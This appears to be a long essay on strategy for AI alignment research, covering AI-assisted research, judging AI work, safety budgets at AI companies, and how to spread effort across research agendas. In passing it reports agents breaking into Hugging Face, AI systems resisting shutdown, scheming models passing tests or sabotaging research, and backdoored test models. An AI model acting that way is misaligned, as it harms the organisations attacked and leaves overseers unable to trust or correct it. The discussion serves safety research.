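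*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had a more favourable result. Its AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time when comparing two AI-written reports, while the experts agreed with one another only 58% of the time. This test used only ten pairs of reports, but it suggests that AI judges sometimes disagree with experts because the experts disagree among themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the TASTE test, which used only pairs the researchers felt confident about, the best model still agreed with them less often than other researchers probably would.

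Debate may work better with human judges than with AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference. The comparison is imperfect because the AI judges got their initial beliefs from a prompt, while the human judges had their own. Still, the result is a reason for caution for developers who want to replace human judges with AI systems trained to imitate them.

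*Automated alignment is harder than you think* identifies a problem that researchers could start working on now. Methods such as debate break a large question into smaller ones, but none has a good way to combine the answers when their errors are related, as in the example of the ten papers. One proposal is to have an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly. Another is a contest in which one team has an agent plant errors in a collection of papers and a second team uses AI to help find them. This would show which kinds of review catch deliberate errors as well as accidental ones.

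### Problems with known answers

Greenblatt and Clymer would test AI systems that do research on solved problems whose answers aren't in the training data. Such problems can also test the people who supervise the systems. Carlsmith suggests testing whether physicists who don't know string theory can use an AI to reproduce recent results in that field. The physicists would be in much the same position as alignment researchers supervising work that they can't judge directly.

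For conceptual research, he suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measuring whether a method helps people find them. Researchers could also build a simple simulated society, have an AI predict how it will develop, and then run the simulation to check the prediction. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records of a finished project to see how well it continues the work compared with people.

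Preparing these problems takes time, and researchers will need new ones whenever a model's training data includes the old ones. They also have to choose problems that test the right skill. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that a model can reason well about science without being good at predicting results. Grading can be unreliable even when people know the answer. On 60 of the paper's examples, the AI grader's marks correlated at only 0.34 with human graders' marks.

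A good test score is stronger evidence against honest error than against sabotage, because a scheming system could have its own reasons to do well on the test.

### Results with checkable proofs

People can check some results without knowing anything about who produced them. Carlsmith gives the example of factoring a large number that is the product of two primes. If someone claims to have found the primes, anyone can multiply them to check, and within reason even a superintelligence couldn't fool them. He contrasts this with testing a solar cell. The usual tests might be enough for one made by an ordinary company, but a superintelligence might be able to build one that passes them and still doesn't work.

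A proof that a computer can check line by line helps guard against both honest error and sabotage. Proofs that only people have read are less secure, because AI systems have already produced convincing but false ones.

A correct proof shows only that a statement follows from certain assumptions. Someone still has to decide whether the statement captures what people mean by safety and whether the assumptions hold for a real model. Researchers can work on this now by looking for statements worth proving, and AI systems could attempt the proofs later. If the systems are unreliable, people would lose little, because an invalid proof would fail when checked.

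### Human conceptual work as a yardstick

Human researchers can also work out their own answers to conceptual questions before they see the AI systems' answers, which makes them less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI reviewer and a human reviewer each miss a fatal flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time. But if the human has learned the subject from the AI and has the same blind spots, both could miss it 20% of the time.

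Cooper and colleagues show how to turn such judgements into a test. They collected 951 critiques of arguments about AI safety, ethics, decision theory and other subjects, and had people rate each critique for qualities such as correctness and how central a point it attacks. They chose critiques because people who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can often agree that an objection to it is good.

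The best model, GPT-5, had an error score of 0.080 when ranking the critiques, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference and sometimes worsened their rankings. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to ranking critiques. The models they tested are from 2025 or earlier.

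One person rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so agreement with the dataset largely means agreement with her. A model might also score well by relying on style, because most of the AI-written critiques are weak and most of the long ones written by the researchers are strong. The dataset would be more useful with more raters who hold different views on alignment. It would also benefit from harder questions, since short critiques took only about 5 to 15 minutes to rate and a real safety case could take months.

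This work is a better hedge than its direct results suggest. AI systems may eventually produce better conceptual research than today's researchers, but people will be better able to recognise it if some of them have already thought hard about the same questions.

### Enhanced and emulated researchers

If people can't make AI research trustworthy, they could try to become better researchers themselves. Carlsmith considers several ways of enhancing human abilities, including brain-computer interfaces and other biological interventions. The most ambitious is whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. All of these approaches are attractive because the researchers might have human values by default.

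Biological enhancement would probably take a long time to develop, and the researchers would still be limited by human speed and numbers. Emulation is the only form Carlsmith knows of that avoids both limits. AI systems could help create the technology, and he is generally less worried about judging AI work in fields outside alignment. But he expects most versions of this plan to require a significant slowdown in AI development.

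Better researchers might not be enough either. Carlsmith says that if AI systems that match the best human experts can't solve alignment, people need some reason to think that enhanced humans could. He still supports careful efforts to enhance humans. Emulation is a hedge mainly for worlds where governments can hold AI back long enough for emulation to be developed, and it would do little for a company with a few months' lead.

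## When safety work is not given enough resources

AI assistance can arrive on time and produce sound research, yet achieve little because the company that owns it uses it for something else. Carlsmith treats this separately from a failure to build an alignment MVP, since the MVP would have solved the problem if it had done enough research. Safety work may lack computing power, staff, time or the attention of the company's leaders.

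A company gains more from moving AI labour to safety when little is there already. Suppose again that each doubling of alignment research adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance that the research is enough. In Cotra's example, where a company has AI labour equivalent to 100,000 people and uses 100 of them for safety, moving another 1,000 over adds about 26 points. If the company already uses 6,000 for safety, the same move adds only 1.7 points.

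### Why Cotra thinks this failure is the most likely

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra called under-resourcing safety work the most likely way for the companies' plan to fail, given the pressure from competitors. Companies will also have more attractive uses for their AI labour. Customers pay for products and services, and Cotra compares safety to biodefence, on which societies spend little because few people want to buy it. A company's leaders might even want to build an enormous lead and gain power for themselves. Just 100 AI workers assigned to safety could outnumber the company's entire previous human safety staff, so the company could truthfully report that its safety work was growing even as that work fell further behind.

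Cotra gives no probability for her forecast, which assumes that companies don't make much more robust commitments. She would also like companies to increase safety's share of resources on a schedule and report it as they do, counting human labour, the computing power used to run AI systems internally, and the effort spent on fine-tuning (further training for particular purposes).

A company that wanted to raise safety work's share of its resources from 6% to 50% in two years would have to increase that share by about 30% every quarter. The share would be only 17% after one year, far short of the goal if takeoff came a year early. But outsiders could see a missed target within three months, whereas they can't check a promise to change direction at the critical moment until that moment comes.

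### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Less than a year later, the company dissolved its Superalignment team of about 25 people and reassigned them.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. After resigning, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

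Five of the sources said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the start. Sutskever was reportedly the only person on the team with enough influence to get more.

The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. The company had said that it expected many teams to contribute to the problem, so it might have counted their compute towards the pledge. But according to one source, it never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The pledge could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. The table shows the share of each year's compute that the pledge would require under each reading, using an invented rate at which OpenAI's total compute doubles every year.

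| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 total each year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% of the 2023 total each year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1% of the 2023 total for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

OpenAI pledged a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so even on the most generous reading, safety's share of its total compute falls to 2.5% by the fourth year. AI labour is likely to become most useful near the end of such a period, when this kind of pledge provides the smallest share.

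### Weaker promises and costly pauses

*Have we already lost?* (2026), an April post on the forum LessWrong, describes the plan many safety researchers were counting on in 2024. Companies would promise to pause if their models became too dangerous. This would gain time to solve the remaining problems with help from AI systems that made research perhaps two or three times as productive. According to the post, researchers put the least effort into working out how to turn AI help into solutions, and many hoped to improvise. One commenter replies that this was one group's plan and that others in the field were deliberately pursuing different ones.

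The post's second part (2026) concludes that voluntary commitments by individual companies seem unlikely to hold. Many companies' safety policies never mention withdrawing a model, and even Anthropic, which pioneered such policies, has made its own much less strict. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

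The companies nevertheless started pausing a few months later. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. By August, the company had paused some of its frontier training and added safety monitoring that increased compute use by about 20%, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic saw no need to pause at the time. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

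On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Most of the first group came from teams that train and run models. Anthropic is redirecting people in the way Cotra doubts companies will redirect AI systems. Mathur doesn't separate alignment research from security work, so the number who will study how to align later models could be small.

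Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) describes experts and former government evaluators who think the companies want public favour and a say in the rules that govern them, as they prepare to sell shares. Even with those motives, a delay would still be real. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports continuing pressure to meet Wall Street's expectations.

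### How much safety gets now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their compute, how much research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic also published its own figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week of 13–20 July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development, and AI-driven research used about 12%.

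If compute is a fair guide to labour, 6% is sixty times the share in Cotra's example. But the figure covers only research compute, which excludes what Anthropic uses to serve customers, and it comes from a single week at a company known for its emphasis on safety. Arb Research's staff figures for 2025, all below 5%, suggest similar shares across the wider industry.

Cotra is most concerned with the share of AI labour that goes to safety, which can't be worked out from these two percentages. It could be anywhere from zero, if none of the safety work is AI-driven, to half, if all of it is. A company could settle this by publishing that share as well.

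Current evidence suggests that companies will make real sacrifices after a frightening incident, so Cotra's 0.1% is probably too low for the most careful ones. She still has good reason to worry about the period when AI can do most of the research. OpenAI failed to keep its pledge under ordinary demand for chips, and before that period had begun, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. The pauses since then were voluntary, and the companies can end them. Anthropic says it would expect its figures to change if companies coordinated on slowing down, which suggests that competition partly explains the current figures.

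### Methods a reluctant developer would adopt

If safety work gets few resources, the resources a method needs matter almost as much as how well it works. If monitoring like OpenAI's increases the compute needed for every research task by 20%, and a company has a fixed amount of compute, work that would have taken 10 months takes 12. A developer with a one-month lead would fall a month behind. If researchers cut the overhead to 5%, the same work would take 10.5 months and the developer would stay ahead. The slowdown could be smaller, since some projects are limited by people or data instead of compute.

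Researchers can roughly estimate a method's value by multiplying how much it helps by the chance that a developer uses it. Suppose a method that needs a lot of resources would reduce the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points, but a developer has only a 30% chance of adopting it. On average, it reduces the risk by 3 points. A method that needs fewer resources, would reduce the risk by 6 points, and has a 90% chance of adoption reduces it by 5.4 points on average. Researchers can therefore do a lot of good by reducing the resources a known method needs, even if they discover nothing new about alignment.

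Claude Sonnet 5 found a small training set for a more capable model, which suggests that cheap training methods may be possible. But a developer reluctant to fund safety work will choose the cheapest method that satisfies its critics. If that method only makes a model look better in tests, it may replace a more expensive one that works. Researchers who develop a cheap method should also publish the cases where it fails.

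Publishing safety methods matters more when nobody knows which company will build the first dangerous system. If five companies are equally likely to build it, a method that one of them keeps secret helps in a fifth of cases, while publishing it could help in all of them. OpenAI accepted this reasoning in 2023 and said it would share its alignment work broadly, including to help with other companies' models. A commenter on *Have we already lost?* says large companies now publish some results late or never, so outsiders may spend months repeating work a company has already done. Companies could avoid this duplication with little downside by sharing safety results that don't reveal how to build more capable models.

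### Evidence that makes developers willing to pay

Events in 2026 support the idea that evidence of danger can bring in resources. WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest, as saying that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more viable. Amodei and Altman both called for a slower pace that September, and Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale until 2027, citing safety.

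Researchers helped people understand the attack, although nobody had planned it as a demonstration. Reports by OpenAI and outsiders showed that it was larger and more serious than the first accounts suggested, and independent researchers found further incidents. This work requires people who have access to records and can read them quickly. It doesn't require a solution to alignment, so a small organisation can do it even if companies are neglecting safety research.

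The kind of evidence also affects what companies pay for. After agents broke into other organisations' computers, OpenAI responded with monitoring. That is sensible, but a developer could spend heavily on monitoring today's agents and still do little research on aligning their successors. To get more alignment research, people may need to show that monitoring isn't enough, for example by building a test in which a model gives subtly bad research advice that the company's own monitors fail to catch.

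KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei as saying that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But Anthropic would still be judging evidence against its own business. Researchers could reduce this conflict of interest by asking companies to say in advance which test results would lead them to move compute to safety work, and how much they would move.

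### Commitments that outsiders can check

OpenAI's pledge shows that a commitment on compute has to specify which compute the company is dividing, what counts as safety, how much safety gets each quarter, and who checks. Cotra doubts that legislators can easily write this into law. A team that makes AI better at judging research could call its work either safety or capabilities, so an inspector would need deep technical knowledge to decide which it is. If competing companies agreed among themselves to spend half of their compute on safety, they might break antitrust law, unless a government exempted them or organised the agreement itself.

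Measuring capabilities research instead would make the checking easier. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips run, including the chip-hours used, the model involved and the job's purpose. Auditors would check the log, and the company would publish the totals. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and customers get 51%. They don't think simple logging is robust enough, because companies would have strong reasons to disguise their research. With additional measures, they argue, the error could be about 6% even with those incentives.

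An error of that size could hide most of a 6% safety budget, but not much of a cut from 66% to 20%. Auditors might therefore enforce a limit on capabilities research more reliably than a small minimum for safety. But a company could use all the compute freed by such a limit to serve customers instead of spending it on alignment.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to study where extra safety compute should come from. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new level, but customers wait longer for better models and people are exposed to the risks at each level for longer. Which source requires the smaller sacrifice depends on how much customers would gain once the takeoff is over.

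In Gan's baseline case, a company takes compute from customers and gives most of it to safety work early on. This reduces the risk of catastrophe to 51% if the risk at full speed is 75%, and to 14% if it is 25%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. A company worried about its lead could therefore do much more for safety without slowing its capabilities research, though it would have to disappoint paying customers.

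These results depend on assumptions about how quickly compute turns into safety, which nobody has measured. They are still relevant to the usual excuse for not committing early, that nobody yet knows what safety research will need. Among the fixed shares Gan tested, committing before anyone knows how well the research works is only slightly worse than committing afterwards, except when the safety work also advances capabilities. Much handoff preparation does, such as making AI systems better researchers, so a commitment should probably limit how much of that work a company can count as safety.

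### Paying for AI labour outside the companies

If companies won't use enough AI labour for safety, outsiders can try to buy that labour themselves. Cotra said that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to human salaries, and that in a few years most of it might go to AI systems doing similar work. She suggested that the foundation track its spending on AI labour separately and check whether that share of its grant money is rising as fast as AI improves. Its grantees could repeatedly test which parts of their work AI can do. If AI becomes unusually good at mathematics, for example, a funder could move money towards mathematical approaches to alignment, where each dollar would buy much more research.

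This money may buy far less when it is most needed, because companies will want the same chips to train stronger models. Cotra suggests investing in assets that gain value when compute becomes expensive, such as shares in chip makers. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion and the price of compute triples. If all the money is in investments that don't grow, it buys a third as much compute as before. If $400 million of it is in assets that also triple, the foundation has $1.8 billion and can buy 60% as much as before.

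AI shares can also fall without compute getting cheaper. Anthropic was worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026. Less than two weeks later, Scripps News put its value at about $1.3 trillion. A foundation could instead own chips and rent them out until it needs them, but it would still have to persuade a company to let it run the best models on them.

A lack of resources for safety work may be the harder problem. Cotra expected that when AI starts to automate AI research, the leading companies would be about a month apart and would still sell their best models, because a company that held back would lose business to the others. She was much less sure that they would keep selling them later. If AI capabilities grow by 5% a month, a one-month lead is a 5% advantage. If growth speeds up to 50% a month, the same lead is a 50% advantage, and the leader may prefer to keep its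 best model secret.

Outsiders can lose access even without such a lead. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, two months after OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. These pauses may well make the public safer, but if the companies keep using such models internally, outside alignment researchers have to work with weaker ones. A commenter on *Have we already lost?* points out that many of the most worrying behaviours don't appear in small models. Relying on weaker models therefore limits what outsiders can study as well as how fast they can work.

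The same post estimates that Anthropic now employs most of the field's safety talent, weighted by skill. Other commenters think this is an overestimate, especially for policy work. If the estimate is roughly right for technical research, a decision by Anthropic about chips or access could affect most of the people able to use them well.

Amodei and Altman have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic says these evaluators will get access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Companies could similarly give outside alignment researchers a fixed amount of time on unreleased models, with the company's security staff monitoring how they use the models. Funders should negotiate this before takeoff begins, while companies still want outside approval and a few thousand hours of compute cost them little.

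## Spreading effort across kinds of research

AI assistance with alignment could arrive late, be unreliable or have too few resources. These problems call for different kinds of work, and a field with hundreds of researchers can do several at once. People often recommend this out of caution, but researchers who care only about expected value should also spread their effort if returns diminish, so that each further unit of one kind of work adds less than the one before.

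The alignment field should give each new unit of effort to whichever kind of research would then add most to the overall chance of a good outcome. As that kind of research gets more effort, each further unit adds less, until the first unit of another kind would add more. If effort can be divided finely, the best split is the one where the next unit would add the same amount in every kind of research that gets any.

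In the worked example, the first unit of effort adds 1.01 percentage points if it goes to handoff preparation and 0.595 if it goes to independent human research. If each further unit of either adds half as much as the last, successive units of handoff preparation add 1.01, 0.505, 0.253 and 0.126 points, and those of independent research add 0.595, 0.298 and 0.149. The five largest gains come from three units of handoff preparation and two of independent research, so a field with five units should divide them that way, for a total of 2.66 points. Five units of handoff preparation would add only 1.96, and five of independent research 1.15.

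The best split depends on how quickly returns fall. If each unit added 95% as much as the last, all five should go to handoff preparation, because even the fifth would add 0.82 points, more than the first unit of independent research. Independent research gets a share of the five only if returns fall by more than about 12% per unit. With 50 units, the best split is even if returns halve with each unit. If the nth unit adds 1/n as much as the first, the best split is 32 units for handoff preparation and 18 for independent research. Nobody has measured how quickly returns to alignment research fall, so the argument supports some spreading better than it supports any particular split.

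### When half a solution is worth nothing

Spreading effort can be a mistake if work achieves nothing until it reaches a threshold. A safety proof with a missing step guarantees nothing, whereas a test that catches half of all dangerous models is already useful. Suppose both kinds of work in the example are like the proof. The first three units of each add nothing, and the fourth adds as much as all four did before, which is 1.89 points for handoff preparation and 1.12 for independent research. The three-to-two split then adds nothing. A field with five units should put four of them into handoff preparation, and it needs eight to reach both thresholds.

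Usually nobody knows where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be at any of the first five units, each unit has a one-in-five chance of being decisive. Returns are then constant, and the field should still put all five units into the better kind of work. If the threshold is most likely somewhere in the middle, success follows the S-shaped curve, and each unit adds more than the last until the halfway point. A small field may therefore do better to finish one line of work before starting another, since it is less likely than a large field to have reached the point where returns fall.

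### Agendas that fail together

Spreading effort also helps less if all the kinds of research fail for the same reason. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, study this problem for defence in depth, which means using several methods to protect a system so that it stays safe if some fail. If ten methods each have an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as for one method.

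Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI abilities or collusion between AI systems. Three techniques train a model on feedback from people, other AI systems or a weaker supervisor. These take few resources to use but have almost all the same weaknesses, because they all build on the standard way of training language models. Six of the seven techniques could fail if models generalise dangerously from their alignment training to new situations. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have strong reasons not to rely on it.

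The analysis is exploratory, and Dung and Mai judged each case by argument instead of experiment. They also contradict themselves in places. For example, they assess iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems. They mark it in their table as safe from deceptive AI, but write in the discussion that its systems may be prone to deception.

Their advice to favour techniques that fail in different conditions, even if some are less reliable, doesn't depend on these details. Suppose two agendas each have a 50% chance of success but share an assumption that has a 60% chance of being true. Both fail if the assumption is false, and each has a five-in-six chance of success if it is true. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 58%, compared with 75% if they were independent. Replacing the second agenda with an unrelated one that has only a 30% chance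 of success raises the chance of at least one success to 65%.

Agendas can share assumptions even if their methods look very different. In inoculation prompting, researchers prompt a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it doesn't learn to behave badly in general. In steering, they change a trained model's internal activity while it runs. The website Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists the same assumptions, word for word, in its entries on both, *Inoculation prompting* (2025) and *Inference-time* (2025). These include that AI progress is generally smooth, that alignment is a superficial feature of a model, and that a model would find it hard to deceive people without practice. The reviewers may have applied one standard list to a whole family of agendas, so researchers working on either one might not accept every assumption. But if both agendas do need these assumptions,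 a funder who supports both is less hedged than it seems.

Developers can also hedge by keeping a method in reserve. Dung and Mai give the example of AI systems that start to resist being shut down. A developer would then benefit from already having another training method that made such resistance less likely.

### One researcher can specialise

A single researcher doesn't need to split her time between kinds of research if the field as a whole spreads its effort. Her work barely changes the value of the next unit, so she can choose the kind that adds most given what everyone else is doing. If others have already done three units of handoff preparation and two of independent research, one more unit of handoff preparation adds 0.126 points and one more of independent research adds 0.149, so she should do independent research full-time. But if she is twice as productive at handoff preparation,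 her unit there counts as two and adds 0.19 points, which makes it the better choice. If she divided her time, she might not reach the threshold in either.

This requires researchers to know roughly what others are doing. Five people who looked only at the first-unit totals would all choose handoff preparation and together add 1.96 points instead of 2.66. If each chose at random, with a 60% chance of picking it, they would add about 2.48 points on average, so even loose coordination gets most of the benefit. A large company or funder can't reason like a single researcher, because its own decisions change how much the next unit is worth.

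### Anthropic's portfolio

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) presents a plan for spreading the company's effort across kinds of research. It describes three scenarios, which differ in how hard it is to make advanced AI safe.

In optimistic scenarios, existing methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback are largely sufficient for alignment, and the main dangers are misuse and disruption to society. Anthropic's safety research would matter less, and the company might turn to helping policymakers. In intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is plausible but a large research effort can prevent it, so the company would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and share those methods. In pessimistic scenarios, the problem is essentially unsolvable. The company would collect evidence that safety methods can't prevent a catastrophe and try to persuade the world not to build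 very advanced AI.

Research on making AI safer and research on measuring how safe it is are both useful in all three scenarios. If the first kind fails, the second can help prove that it failed. Anthropic expected safety research to make the most difference in intermediate scenarios, so it didn't try to help equally in all three. This is the leverage argument applied to a whole company. But Anthropic gave no probabilities and didn't say how it would divide its staff or computing power, so outsiders can't check whether the division matches its expectations.

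Anthropic also recognised that the best and worst scenarios could look the same until AI is very powerful. A model that passes even very hard tests might be safe, or it might be deceiving its testers. The company concluded that it should assume a pessimistic scenario may be true until it has enough evidence against it.

These scenarios describe how hard alignment is, not how well AI assistance works, so they don't match the four worlds. In a pessimistic scenario, for example, AI systems could still be excellent researchers, and their most useful result would be evidence that developers should stop.

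The essay was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026, but in later statements the company put more weight on a future full of capable AI. In its recommendations for other researchers, Anthropic imagines worlds that AI has already transformed and asks what technical work people can do today to help developers there. In August 2026, it called automating alignment research increasingly important.

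The company's preparation for pessimistic scenarios now seems weaker. In 2023, it planned to commit publicly to develop models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. Evidence that AI can't be made safe helps only if developers act on it, and in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, although it has since delayed training a model.

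### Which kinds of work are robust?

To find out which kinds of work keep their value across the worlds, a researcher can rank them by weighted total, vary the worlds' probabilities within a reasonable range, and see whether each kind keeps its rank.

The table does this for the two kinds of work from the worked example and three others that people often recommend. Test models are models that researchers train to be misaligned so that they can study them. The first four columns of figures show the gain from the first unit in each world, in percentage points; all of these gains are invented. The last three show the weighted total if the success world has a 60%, 40% or 20% chance and the failure worlds keep their relative probabilities.

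| Kind of work | Success | Late | Unreliable | Under-resourced | Total at 60% | Total at 40% | Total at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff preparation | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.34 | 1.01 | 0.68 |
| Generalisation research | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Interpretability | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Test models | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
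| Independent human research | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Handoff preparation falls from first place to last as the success world becomes less likely, so it fails the test. The three new kinds of work each rise one place and keep their order. Independent research also has a fairly stable rank, but near the bottom, so a project needs a rank that is high as well as stable.

Interpretability is most valuable if AI-assisted alignment proves unreliable, because it might reveal whether a model that passes every test is deceiving people. Anthropic thought detecting such deception would be very difficult with interpretability and nearly impossible with other approaches. The company hoped to reverse engineer models well enough to audit them as programmers review code, which it called "a big, risky bet". This work may be of little use until it covers enough of a model, because an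 audit of one half could miss deception in the other.

*Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), another entry in the shallow review, describes a less ambitious approach. Researchers use simple tools on specific problems, such as detecting hidden goals, without first understanding the whole model, so partial progress is useful. In the late world, either approach may help less if the danger comes from a new kind of AI. One small agenda in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* starts from the concern that current interpretability methods won't transfer to AI that runs on very different hardware.

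Researchers know what is wrong with a test model, so they can check whether a safety method finds or fixes the flaw. Dung and Mai cite a study in which researchers trained a model to misbehave whenever its prompt contained a certain trigger, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A clear demonstration like this may persuade a reluctant company to spend more on safety, which is why test models are useful in the under-resourced world.

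Anthropic planned to train traits such as deception into models too weak to be dangerous and measure how the traits change with model size, in order to anticipate them in larger models. But a model trained to deceive may differ from one that learns to deceive on its own. If the difference is large, the figures for test models are too high.

Generalisation research is the study of how a model's training affects its behaviour in situations the training didn't cover. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists several ways a model could do well in training and still act unsafely elsewhere, including unfamiliar inputs, a badly specified reward and a failure of human oversight. A better understanding of generalisation could help with all of these. It is also relevant if AI-assisted alignment succeeds, because people will have to decide whether AIs that behave well on research humans can check will also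 behave well on research humans can't check.

One of Anthropic's projects was to trace a model's answers back to its training data. If a model role-plays a deceptive AI, it may be repeating a story it has read, or it may have learned that AI assistants are deceptive. Only the second is likely to affect its behaviour in many other situations. Dung and Mai call research on how models generalise one of the most pressing areas, since six of the seven techniques they studied depend on generalisation. This research could still be of little use if its results are too general to guide a developer or apply only to today's models.

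The ranking also depends on which failure is most likely. Suppose the success and under-resourced worlds each have a 40% chance and the other two each have a 10% chance. Test models then rise to second place, with a total of 0.79, and interpretability falls to fourth, with 0.69.

A researcher who varies only the probabilities can still be wrong about the gains. If the true gains from generalisation research are 30% lower than the table's figures in every world, generalisation research ranks last when the success world has a 20% or 40% chance, and fourth when it has a 60% chance.

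If all five kinds of work are available and each additional unit of one kind yields half as much as the last, a field with five units of effort should spend one on each kind when the success world has a 20% or 40% chance. At 60%, it should replace the unit of independent research with a second unit of handoff preparation. So people who disagree widely about the companies' plan might still agree on most of the field's portfolio. This assumes that the gains from different kinds of work can be added together. If interpretability and test models both mainly help people detect the same kind of deception, the table overstates the value of doing both.

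### Unfinished agendas as preparation

Independent research would rank higher if AI systems could finish what people start. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that they could, and that this reasoning holds even for someone who thinks slow AI progress is unlikely. Independent research would then serve as preparation in the success world as well as a hedge in the late world. To match handoff preparation at the original probabilities, it would have to add about 1.34 points in the success world instead of 0.3.

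Commenters on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* disagree about how much an unfinished agenda is worth. One thinks people undervalue long-horizon research because they treat their most likely future as certain. Another accepts that giving a future AI researcher half a paper on decision theory is better than giving it nothing, but thinks short timelines make such work about ten times less useful, so an agenda worth 3 points if finished would be worth only 0.3. People could have spent the same hours on the safety of systems that already exist or soon will.

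The experiments so far give mixed support. Wen and colleagues' agents progressed faster when people assigned them different topics, but Chen and colleagues' agents did about as well with their own ideas as with ideas from human researchers. Both studies had automatic scores, which a theoretical agenda lacks. A more informative experiment would give some agents only a research question, as Kirgis and colleagues did, and give others the same question with a researcher's half-finished notes.

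If notes help AI systems continue the research, researchers should write them for a successor who can't ask questions. They should define the problem, explain what would count as progress and record what they tried without success. This takes little extra time and would help human successors too.

### Kinds of work across the four worlds

The table lists the main kinds of work people could do now. "High" means the first unit might add at least 0.8 points in that world, "medium" means 0.4 to 0.8, and "low" means less. The ratings are rough judgements.

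| Kind of work | Success | Late | Unreliable | Under-resourced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelines and training for AI researchers | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Better ways to judge AI research | High | Low | High | Medium |
| Safety claims that a computer can check | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Human conceptual research | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Theory that doesn't depend on today's designs | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
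| Safety methods that need little computing power | Medium | Medium | Low | High |
| Evidence of danger and commitments that outsiders can check | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Interpretability | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Test models | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Generalisation research | High | High | High | Medium |

Evidence of danger is the hardest to rate, because it may do most good by changing which world comes about.

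### Where people work now

Arb Research's latest shallow review covers the year to 30 November 2025 and estimates the number of full-time workers on many of the research agendas. The reviewers also guessed how difficult an alignment problem each agenda is meant to address. The table shows a selection of the agendas.

| Agenda | Full-time workers | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting models through ordinary training | Over 500 | Average |
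| Reverse engineering models | 100–200 | Worst case |
| Sparse coding, which separates a model's internal activity into concepts | 50–100 | Average |
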